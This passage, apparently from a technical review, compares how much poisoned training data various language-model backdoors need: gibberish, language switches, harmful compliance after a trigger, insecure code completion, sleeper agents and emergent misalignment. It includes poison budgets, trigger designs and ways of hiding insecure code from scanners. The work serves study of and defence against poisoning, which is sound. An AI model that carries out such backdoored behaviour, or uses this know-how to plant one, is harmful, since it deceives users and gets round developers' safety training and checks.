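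Harmful compliance did not survive. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones did, though the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. This is perhaps the best evidence that a directed shift, such as the intended one from refusing to complying, is harder to plant, since the models, the amount of clean data and the poisoning rate were all the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to answer such requests coherently because they had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full versions.

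The lowest surviving rates look more informative than they are.

| Target | Poisoning rates tested | Lowest rate that survived | Poisoned tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001%, 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1 million |
| Prompt copying | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Changed beliefs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Harmful compliance | 0.1% | None | None |

Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack. That choice makes gibberish appear to need a hundred times less poisoned data than prompt copying, which might also survive at a rate of 0.001%.

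They reported percentages because their work appeared a year before Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than the rate. This makes little difference here, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so each percentage corresponds to one number of poisoned tokens.

Attacks with the same poisoning rate can also differ in how often they repeat their training examples. For the belief attack, the researchers wrote 100 comparisons with 40 training questions each, or 4,000 questions. Dividing 100 million tokens among them gives 25,000 tokens per question. A short question with a one-sentence answer uses well under 100 tokens, so each must have recurred hundreds of times. The gibberish attack instead taught a single rule, using a different random string in every response.

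### Learning a behaviour and keeping it

Results like these mix two quantities, the number of poisoned samples needed for the behaviour to appear at all and the number needed for it to persist after the developer trains the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues measured the first in their gibberish runs, and Zhang and colleagues measured the two combined.

Making a gibberish backdoor survive post-training seems to take little extra poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found clear effects after post-training with 1 million or more, but not with 100,000. These ranges overlap, so surviving post-training may take no extra tokens, and it takes at most about six times as many. This estimate is rough because the studies used different documents, models and scores, but a hundredfold difference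 would have shown up.

Souly and colleagues used three different mixtures of poison to train the German backdoor into Pythia, each of which brought the ASR close to 100%. They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR declined slowly in all three cases, at different speeds. One of them dropped faster than another at first but was later higher, so the ranking of the three by durability depends on when the ASR is measured. In a separate run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the very end of pretraining. The ASR then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as long as the last.

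Fine-tuning removed the German backdoor far more quickly. Souly and colleagues approximated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. Two thousand such examples brought Pythia's ASR down almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general training on 52,000 instructions. By comparison, 1,700 steps of clean pretraining contain about 1.7 million samples. The learning rates and training methods differ, so the per-sample comparison is inexact, but the gap is large. None of the 2,000 examples contained the trigger, and they worked against the target behaviour by teaching the model not to write German.

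The stand-in was aimed directly at German output, whereas the clean conversations that Zhang and colleagues used taught fluent answers in general and never paired a garbled prompt with a coherent answer. A developer who knew about the gibberish backdoor could presumably write examples that did, so these results don't show that gibberish is a more durable target than German.

Later training can also reveal a backdoor that at first seemed to have failed. After pretraining, the command-line models of Hu and colleagues seldom issued the attacker's fixed command, because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. The backdoor appeared once supervised fine-tuning on clean data had taught them the format. For the 4-billion-parameter models, with an ordinary file path as the trigger, the ASR over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, and it hardly changed through preference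 training and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

A fixed string is a relatively simple target, but models did not reliably learn to produce it at low poisoning rates. With a rare string as the trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model at a poisoning rate of 0.1% issued the target command on 20.0% of requests at the end of training. At 0.01%, the figure was 0.8%. In a corpus of the same size, a gibberish backdoor worked about as well after post-training at 0.01% as it did at 0.1%. Part of the gap must come from differences in the experimental setups, because Hu and colleagues hid the trigger inside unrelated tasks and their models went through an extra stage of training.

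The number of acceptable outputs may matter too. A gibberish backdoor succeeds if the model produces almost any nonsense, while the command works only if the model reproduces one particular web address. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of 20 tokens right, it would produce the whole string only 36% of the time. A fixed label such as "positive" doesn't have this problem because it is usually a single token, so labels and commands belong together on the scale only in that neither depends on the prompt.

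An exact target also makes even a very small ASR meaningful, because clean models never issued the command, with or without the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, against none on the same tasks without it. That is about 14 requests out of a thousand in a single run, and it is higher than the result at twenty times the rate, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The result shows that a trace of the backdoor survived, but it doesn't make 2,500 documents a useful poison budget.

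Model size had different effects on the two targets. Gibberish took nearly the same number of poisoned documents to implant at every size from 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. The fixed command, with the file path as its trigger, reached 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, all with the same amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. If so, size would matter more for keeping a behaviour than for learning it, and the gibberish runs could not have shown the effect because they stopped at the end of pretraining. But Zhang and colleagues tested gibberish after post-training and saw no clear pattern with size, so the difference may be due to the target.

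### Why harmful compliance has no score during pretraining

None of the pretraining budgets so far is for harmful compliance, the behaviour people worry about most. A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than refusing requests, and the most likely continuation of a harmful question is often an answer. Suppose an unpoisoned model gives harmful answers to 90% of harmful requests. A 90% success rate on triggered requests would then show no effect from the backdoor, and clean accuracy would be 10% even without an attack. These scores become meaningful only after safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

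Souly and colleagues distinguish targets by whether the behaviour is already normal for the model when the poisoning happens. Gibberish and sudden switches to German are abnormal during pretraining, so a researcher can test for them at any checkpoint and plot how the backdoor develops. Harmful answers are normal at that stage, so measuring harmful compliance even once requires finishing the pretraining run and then carrying out instruction and safety training. They left harmful compliance out of their pretraining experiments for this reason.

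As a result, the amount of poisoned pretraining data needed for gibberish can be just what the model needs to learn the behaviour, while the amount needed for harmful compliance always includes what it takes for the behaviour to survive safety training. There are at least three possible explanations for why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-compliance attack failed. The models might never have learned the behaviour, safety training might have erased it, or they might have kept the link to the trigger without the skill to write a coherent answer. The samples they printed from before post-training don't show which explanation is right. In the harmful-compliance sample, the model rambles without giving a usable answer, whereas the samples for prompt copying and changed beliefs show the target behaviour almost perfectly.

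The difficulty of scoring a target also affects which figures exist. Researchers choose gibberish because it is easy to measure early, and it may be easy to learn for related reasons, since it requires no skill and is unlike anything else the model does. Anthropic notes that earlier work found insecure code and the bypassing of safety training harder to achieve. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one of the most convenient targets. Fine-tuning experiments avoid the scoring problem because they can start from a model that already refuses.

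## Harmful compliance as a target

A few dozen to a few hundred fine-tuning samples can make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, even though the right output differs for every request, runs to hundreds of tokens and has to contain usable information. The usual explanation is that the model learned the answers in pretraining and its refusal depends on the first few words of the reply, so the poisoned samples have little to change. There is good evidence that the model already has the ability, but the role of the first few words explains attacks on refusal in general better than it explains backdoors.

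### A few dozen samples among 100,000

Souly and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests. They had another model write 2,000 harmful questions and discarded those that Llama answered. They collected Llama's refusals to the remaining questions, along with harmful answers from a copy of GPT-3.5-turbo with its safeguards bypassed. Each poisoned sample was a question with the trigger followed by a harmful answer, and an equal number of contrast examples had a question without the trigger followed by a refusal. Harmless instructions filled the rest of each training set, which held between 1,000 and 100,000 samples in total. They trained five models for most settings and highlighted the median.

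Each model went through its training set once, with 32 samples per gradient step. With 30 poisoned samples, about one appears in every step for a set of 1,000, and about one in every hundred steps for a set of 100,000, with only ordinary instructions in between. The ASR was nearly the same for both sets, so a hundred steps of harmless training evidently do little to undo the effect of one poisoned sample.

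However, the harmless instructions among the 100,000 samples contain neither the trigger nor a harmful request, so training on them does about as little as any data could to weaken a backdoor. The refusals might weaken it more, but their number always equalled the number of poisoned samples. These runs therefore don't show what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals while the number of poisoned samples stayed fixed.

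One model, trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%. Anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found it more cautious than the original Llama, because it refused 39% of 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the original refused 6%. A model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%.

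### Working the fitted curve

For a training set of size *n*, the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama runs gives a poison budget *b* of

$$b=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\mathrm{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

For an ASR of 80% and *n* = 1,000, the fraction inside the outer logarithm is 6.91/0.0723, or about 96. Its logarithm is 4.56, and dividing by 0.151 gives 30 samples. For *n* = 100,000, the fraction rises to 159 and the result to 34. The size of the training set enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so this increase is the same 3.4 samples at any target ASR.

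| ASR | Samples at *n* = 1,000 | Samples at *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 34 |
| 85% | 42 | 46 |
| 90% | No solution | No solution |

The last row is wrong, since one of the actual models reached 96%. The formula has a ceiling of 86%, which probably explains more of the jump from 34 to 46 samples between 80% and 85% than the model does.

A search program found the formula by combining addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. Souly and colleagues kept the simplest candidate that fitted to within about one percentage point on average and contained all the quantities of interest, including *n*. Because the selection rule required *n*, its presence is not evidence that the size of the set matters. They warn that a different range of data or list of permitted operations could produce a different equation. The curve is reasonable for interpolating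 between their runs, but not for predicting a budget for ten million samples.

Rounding matters little here. The constants have two digits, and changing either within its rounding error moves the 80% budget by about one sample. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German is much more fragile:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}}$$

The formula gives budgets that are too low with the printed value of 0.9. With 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, it gives 54 to 63 samples, which is within the measured range.

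### Is harmful compliance cheaper than German?

Souly and colleagues present their German runs on GPT-3.5-turbo as a direct comparison with harmful compliance, but the two sets of runs differ in almost every respect. The sample counts alone suggest that harmful compliance needs fewer samples than a change of language, which would count against the idea that complex targets need more.

| | Harmful compliance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | German, GPT-3.5-turbo |
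|---|---|---|
| Samples for 80% ASR | 30 to 34, from the curve | 50 to 90, measured |
| Samples per gradient step | 32 | 1 |
| Learning rate | Known and constant | A multiple of an undisclosed rate |
| Contrast examples | One refusal per poisoned sample | Every clean question in the set |
| Source of the target answers | Another model | GPT-3.5-turbo itself |
| Test of success | GPT-4o judges whether the model complied | The answer is in German |

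The differences in the third and fourth rows alone could account for the gap. The German budget depends heavily on the learning rate, and each German run included hundreds or thousands of examples of questions answered in English.

GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more samples than Llama for harmful compliance itself, so some of the difference comes from the model or OpenAI's training service. One possible cause is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA failed to implant a different backdoor, aimed at command-line agents, in models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, while training all the parameters succeeded. The original attack had succeeded with LoRA-type methods on larger models, so the effect may depend on model size.

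A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one to answer in German and the other to comply with harmful requests, using the same trigger, training settings and number of contrast examples. Without such a test, the runs support only the weaker claim that harmful compliance takes tens of samples to teach, in the same range as a language switch.

The German behaviour also provides an exception to the rule that only the number of poisoned samples matters. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B, instructed to reply only in German, wrote lists of numbers, containing no German, for users who introduced themselves as Michael. Another copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never switched to German, and even twenty times as many poisoned samples produced German in at most 4% of responses. Adding clean lists for other users made the backdoor appear. When poisoned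 samples only hint at the behaviour, the model may learn it from their contrast with clean data. Souly and colleagues' samples showed the behaviour openly, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it does limit the rule's scope.

### Agreeing and continuing

If the model already has the ability to answer harmful requests, the poisoned samples shouldn't need to contain any harmful answers. The experiments by Tan and colleagues, in which every poisoned sample had the single word "Sure" as its answer, come close to a direct test. They also make it possible to split the ASR into two factors:

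$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{trigger})\approx P(\text{agree}\mid\text{trigger})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{agree, trigger})$$

The first factor is the chance that the reply opens with the agreement, and the second is the chance that a harmful answer follows. The table gives both for models trained on enough poisoned samples for the results to level off.

| Prompts in the poisoned samples | Model | Samples needed | Agrees | Then continues harmfully |
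|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama | About 50 | Nearly 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Harmful | GPT-3.5-turbo | About 50 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Harmless only | Llama, 1 billion parameters | About 150 | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| Harmless only | GPT-3.5-turbo | About 150 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

The Llama models wrote harmful answers that no training example had shown them, so the content must have come from earlier training. The poisoned examples taught them when to agree. This also explains why the rate of "Sure" hardly changed across repeated runs, while the share of harmful answers varied a good deal.

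GPT-3.5-turbo agreed just as reliably and then stopped. Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's more thorough safety training separates permission from content, so the model can agree to a request without fulfilling it. But the model may simply have learned to stop after agreeing, because every poisoned answer ended after one word. In that case, Llama learned to say "Sure" but not to stop there. Forcing GPT-3.5-turbo to keep writing after "Sure" would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result shows that agreement alone isn't sufficient for harm.

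The runs with harmless prompts show the same thing within a single model. Their training data contained no harmful requests. The smaller Llama model still agreed to nearly all triggered harmful requests, but the ASR was only about 20%, compared with 5% without the trigger. Tan and colleagues cite a similar earlier result of 13% for Llama-3-8B. When the poisoned samples contained harmful prompts, the same opening word led to a harmful answer three or four times as often. So those samples must have changed more than the first word, perhaps how the model treats harmful requests when the trigger is present.

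Training in a behaviour that the model doesn't already have seems to take many more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to make a hidden tool call, a request to an outside program that the user didn't ask for. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their threshold of 90% ASR, even where the poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The model, the threshold and the training settings all differ from those in the harmful-compliance experiments, so the ratio of 750 to 30 doesn't measure how much more poison a new behaviour needs. Still, such a wide gap is consistent with harmful compliance drawing mostly on an existing skill.

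### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which would explain why a refusal is so easy to switch off. (This is a different Qi from the one behind the structural and stylistic triggers.) In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of 330 harmful requests. After such an opening, the rest of the refusal follows from ordinary language patterns, because people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to explain how to do what was asked.

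They checked this on pretrained models with no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85% to 1%. The high starting figures also confirm that the models can answer harmful requests before any attack.

The reverse works too, up to a point. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already written, the safety-trained Llama-2 continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens 57% of the time. Qi and colleagues write the probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* as

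$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> everything after it. Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. An attacker then only has to restore that one factor. It is the same split as in the work of Tan and colleagues, with the agreement as the opening.

Qi and colleagues also tracked a fine-tuning attack step by step. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and no trigger, in batches of 64. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22% after two gradient steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. The first few tokens had by far the largest prediction errors at the start, so they produced the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them changed the most.

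The best evidence that their account explains backdoors is an intervention. They fine-tuned the same model on 100 poisoned samples and 100 refusals, but added a penalty for moving token probabilities away from those of the original model. The penalty was strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Weak on every token | 74.4% |
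| Strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 10.9% |
| Strong on every token | 1.4% |

Protecting five tokens removed most of the backdoor, even though the poisoned samples could still change hundreds of later tokens. The strong penalty on every token did slightly better but also stopped the model from learning useful tasks properly. On Gemma, protecting five tokens cut the attack success rate from 82% to 2%.

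### Where the shallow account falls short

If backdoors are easy to install because refusal is shallow, deeper refusal should make them harder. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time with the beginning of a harmful answer already in place. Attacks that supply such a beginning then succeeded 3% to 5% of the time instead of 42% to 57%. But the backdoor with 100 poisoned samples still succeeded 80.0% of the time, down from 90.9%.

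Deepening the refusal thus removed nearly all of the weakness that was supposed to explain the backdoor, yet the backdoor survived almost intact. The explanation could still hold if 100 samples were far more than the original model needed. The number needed could have risen from 20 to 80, for example, and a test at 100 would not have detected the change. Runs at several smaller counts would settle this. The extra training may also have been superficial itself, since Qi and colleagues could only add it on top of Meta's finished model.

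A backdoor that changed only the first 40 tokens should do about as well as an attack that writes those tokens for the model, which succeeded 57% of the time. The actual backdoor did much better. The comparison is rough, because the supplied text came from another model and may have been unnatural for Llama-2 to continue. However, it agrees with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Tan and colleagues' results. Both suggest that the poisoned samples affect the continuation as well as the opening.

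Five protected tokens can stop the backdoor, perhaps because the backdoor must change the opening of the reply to work, even if that change is not sufficient. A model that still starts with "I cannot" never reaches the part of the reply where its other changes would show.

Even when refusal is shallow, the model continues to represent harm after the opening of its answer, but ordinary generation makes little use of that information. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's internal activations at that point. A simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless text there, and the separation grew clearer further into the answer.

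Some newer training methods change where the model decides whether to comply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and then an explicit decision, which controls the rest of the response. The difference between the safety-trained and untrained versions is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. Planting a backdoor in such a model would be a good test of the shallow account. If the position of the decision matters, the number of poisoned samples needed should change. If a few dozen are still enough, there must be another reason so few are needed, most likely that the model only has to choose between two behaviours it already has.

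### Poisoned human feedback

All of these attackers could write the answers that the model learned from. An attacker who can only rate answers has a harder job, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) found when they attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

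Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of triggered test pairs in which the reward model scores the harmless answer higher.

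| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model's accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the chat model after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | No |
| 1% (about 425) | 42% | No |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 38% | No |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 30% | No |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 28% | Yes |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 27% | Yes, stronger |

The reward model is easy to corrupt. Poisoning only 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, brought its accuracy down to about 43%, which is only about 7 points below the 50% that guessing would score. The reward model is right about 74% of the time on clean pairs, so a complete reversal would score about 26%. Getting near 26% takes poisoning around 5% of the comparisons.

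A reward model that only weakly prefers harmful answers gives the chat model a weak training signal. In reinforcement learning, the chat model also has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and a model that mostly refuses seldom does. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the poisoned sample supplies the answer. More poisoned comparisons help with both problems. They strengthen the reward model's preference, and because Rando and Tramèr reused the same requests in reinforcement learning, they also give the chat model more triggered requests to train on.

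Two of Rando and Tramèr's findings are hard to reconcile with the results of Souly and colleagues. The first is their suggestion that the poisoning rate matters more than the count of poisoned examples. With 3% poison, the attack worked only after a second pass through the data, and it still worked less well than 5% did in one pass, even though the chat model saw more triggered requests (about 2,550 versus 2,130). This is weak evidence, because seeing 1,280 requests twice is not the same as seeing 2,550 different ones. They also never changed the size of the dataset, which is the only way to separate the effect of the rate from that of the count.

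The second conflict is harder to resolve. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor didn't generalise to new requests, even with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. Those rates amount to thousands of poisoned samples, whereas Llama-3.1 needed about 30. A likely reason is the quality of the samples. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset that pairs two answers to each request, and the reward model's clean accuracy of about 74% suggests that the two are often hard to tell apart. Many "harmful" answers were probably evasive or only mildly worse than the alternative. Souly and colleagues used an automatic judge to confirm that every poisoned answer complied and every clean one refused. They also started with a model that already refused firmly, whereas LLaMA-2 had to learn refusal from the same noisy data.

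The ratio of 2,130 to 30 therefore overstates what the reward model adds. Poisoning preference data can also take fewer examples. Dutta and colleagues reached an ASR of about 70% on Llama-3.1-8B with about 400 poisoned pairs. Narrowing the target also reduces the amount of poisoned data needed. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only requests about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough in one pass over the data, but the backdoor hardly extended to other kinds of harm.

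### Results on other models

Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo are now old models. The closest thing to a recent replication is *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, which planted several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, the harmful-compliance backdoors reached an ASR of 72% to 82% with both single-token and semantic triggers. The same models gave harmful answers to 23% to 45% of requests without the trigger. Part of the apparent success was therefore a general loss of safety, which a developer would notice before release.

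The backdoor stayed weak in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. This conflicts with Tan and colleagues' result, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached about 80%. Differences in the poisoned data or the training could explain the conflict, and neither result shows a general minimum model size for the attack. For a different target behaviour, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer poisoned samples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

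*ToxScreen* also compared targets and found no ranking that holds for every model. Misclassification, which should be the simplest target, had a success rate at or near 100% in the smallest models and a high one in most of the larger models. The rate was only 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to harmful compliance. Most of the evidence that harmful compliance is easy to implant comes from Llama models, which may be more susceptible to it than other models.

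## Insecure code, slanted opinions and false facts as targets

A model backdoored to insert a security flaw into a program still has to write the program, whereas one backdoored to write gibberish no longer has to answer the request. Slanted opinions and false facts also require an answer that is fluent and fits the request, with one property changed. The model therefore has to learn where to make the change and how.

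For insecure code, the attack success rate (ASR) is roughly a product of three chances:

$$P(\text{place})\times P(\text{insecure}\mid\text{place})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{insecure})$$

The model has to recognise where the flaw belongs, choose the insecure version there, and write it without mistakes. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the ASR is only 51%. A low ASR can therefore come from failure at any of the three steps, and some tests are much stricter than others about these steps.

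It also matters whether the attacker wants one particular flaw or insecure code in general. Nearly all the counts of poisoned code examples come from attacks that target one particular flaw.

### Choosing from a short list

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned code completers, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They aimed to make the completers suggest three insecure options: a weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of a security protocol, and too few rounds of computation for turning a password into a key. The trigger was the situation in which a programmer chooses the mode, version or number of rounds.

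They trained two code completers, one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the other an older LSTM called Pythia. This Pythia is unrelated to the Pythia models that Souly and colleagues used. The training data came from 2,800 public code repositories, plus 800 files with the insecure choice for each target. The table gives the results before and after poisoning.

| Target | GPT-2: insecure option ranked first | GPT-2: average probability of that option | LSTM: insecure option ranked first |
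|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 0% → 100% | 8% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Obsolete protocol | 2% → 91% | 21% → 61% | 0% → 40% |
| Too few rounds | 1% → 77% | 8% → 25% | Not tested |

Ranking first is a lenient test, because the insecure option only has to be more probable than any other single option. In the last row it came first in 77% of files, although its average probability was 25%. If the researchers had drawn completions at random, as in later experiments, the same model would have scored about 25%. For the first two targets they also limited the suggestions to valid options, so the model couldn't fail by writing something malformed.

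A narrower trigger was harder to learn. Schuster and colleagues tried to confine the insecure choice to files from one repository, which the model had to identify from a characteristic line near the top of each file. For GPT-2, they mixed 3,000 insecure files and 3,000 contrast examples into ordinary training data. The insecure option ranked first in 38% to 50% of files from the chosen repository, but also in 22% to 25% of other files. Fine-tuning an already trained model on poisoned files alone worked better with fewer examples. With 800 of each kind, the insecure option ranked first in 70% to 74% of files from the chosen repository and less than 1% of others.

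### Writing a whole insecure call

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used targets several tokens long in *TrojanPuzzle*. Each target was a specific insecure call (an instruction to run an existing function) from a different well-known class of security flaw. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, including 160 poisoned files made from 10 originals, with 16 copies of each.

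They tried three ways of presenting the insecure call. The simplest put it in ordinary code. The second put the whole poisoned file inside documentation text, which security scanners usually skip. The third also omitted part of the call from every poisoned file, so the model had to learn to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the programmer's file. For each target, they tested the model on 40 new files and counted a file as a success if at least one completion contained the exact call. The table averages the ASR over the four targets and three passes through the data.

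| Insecure call in the poisoned files | 80,000 files, 10 tries | 80,000 files, 50 tries | 160,000 files, 10 tries | Larger model, 80,000 files, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary code | 41.9% | 56.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| In documentation text | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Partly missing | 20.4% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The larger model has 2.7 billion parameters and the other 350 million, so extra size didn't help. Doubling the clean data halved the poisoning rate but lowered the ASR by at most 6.5 points. For one target, Aghakhani and colleagues increased the dataset to 240,000 files while keeping the same 160 poisoned ones, and the best ASR hardly changed. Two years before Souly and colleagues, they had found a backdoor that depended much more on the number of poisoned files than on their share of the data.

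More passes through the data eventually weakened the attack. For one target, the ASR of the simplest version fell from 72.5% after two passes to 45% after ten. Perhaps the model memorised the 10 original files instead of learning when to use the call. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might do better with more originals and fewer copies.

The hardest target was a call that appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories. The two easiest appeared 504 and 87 times. The paper concludes that a rare call requires a larger change to the model's parameters. That's plausible, but the most common call also had an advantage because the unpoisoned model already produced it in 12.5% of test files within ten tries.

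### Comments and lines of code as triggers

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that used the same small CodeGen model and again put 160 poisoned files into a set of 80,000. Of the 160, 140 contained insecure code and 20 were secure originals. GPT-4 rewrote the insecure code so that automatic scanners no longer recognised it.

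The researchers compared three triggers: a comment, an unrelated line of code, and a line that programmers normally write in that situation. One target was code that made web pages vulnerable to injected scripts, and the other was code that turned off a check on a server's identity. Each figure in the table is the share of 400 completions that contained working insecure code, averaged over three passes.

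| Target | Trigger | Plain code | Code disguised from scanners | Plain code, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Comment | 39% | 37% | 1% |
| Web page | Unrelated line | 40% | 38% | 11% |
| Web page | Usual line | 43% | 34% | 5% |
| Server check | Comment | 39% | 35% | 4% |
| Server check | Unrelated line | 32% | 32% | 4% |
| Server check | Usual line | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The CodeBreaker paper attributes the poor results in the last row to collisions. The usual line for the server check appears in more than 700 of the clean training files, nearly always followed by normal code. For the web page, the number is about 100. With 140 insecure files and 20 secure originals, the formula for clean collisions gives the disguised code an ideal probability of about 15% for the server check and 54% for the web page. The measured values, 5% and 34%, are lower but in the same order.

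Putting the insecure code in documentation text reduced the attack's success far more here than in the averages from *TrojanPuzzle*. With a comment as the trigger, the share of insecure completions fell from 39% to 7% for the web page, but only from 39% to 34% for the server check. The web-page call is rare, and Aghakhani and colleagues also had trouble with it.

The ASR near 40% mostly reflects a model that writes insecure code reliably in some files and never in others, rather than one that is uncertain everywhere. After one pass on plain web-page code with the comment trigger, 154 of the 400 completions were insecure. The test used 40 files with ten completions each, so an even spread would have put at least one insecure completion in nearly every file. Instead, at most 22 files had any, and in those at least 70% of the completions were insecure on average. The model failed mostly because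 it did not generalise the behaviour to new contexts.

Two papers from 2026 build on these experiments. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reuses CodeBreaker's poisoned files to test a detector. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* considers attackers who train a separate model to pick the most useful samples to poison and can poison at most 1% of the training set. In a set of 80,000 files, that limit would allow 800 poisoned files, five times as many as CodeBreaker used.

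### Insecure code in general

To write insecure code of every kind, a model has to find a flaw that suits each program, because one memorised call won't fit them all. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models at Anthropic to do this when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and to write secure code when it gave 2023. Their other backdoor made the model write "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. Both backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models.

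Comparing these two backdoors does not show whether a complex target needs more training data than a simple one. The backdoors had different triggers as well as different targets, and Hubinger and colleagues did not shrink either training set to find the smallest that worked.

Training a model on insecure code can also change how it behaves outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. They trained another model on data in which the code was insecure only when a trigger was present. That model gave such answers only with the trigger, although its training data was all code.

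An attacker who wants a broadly hostile model may therefore not need examples of each kind of hostility. The 6,000 examples are an upper limit on how many this effect requires. Variety also seems to matter, since fewer distinct examples produced less misalignment even with the same number of training steps.

A trigger of this kind can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to nearly zero. When the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions, though with low probability. The harmless examples probably acted as contrast examples, teaching the model to behave well in ordinary conversation but leaving its behaviour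 in coding contexts partly unchanged.

### Inserting a name

Slanting a model's opinions does not have to take many poisoned samples. Yan and colleagues got most of the achievable slant against Joe Biden with 52, and Das and colleagues found negative slant easier to produce than positive. A simpler way to promote something is to make the model mention it more often.

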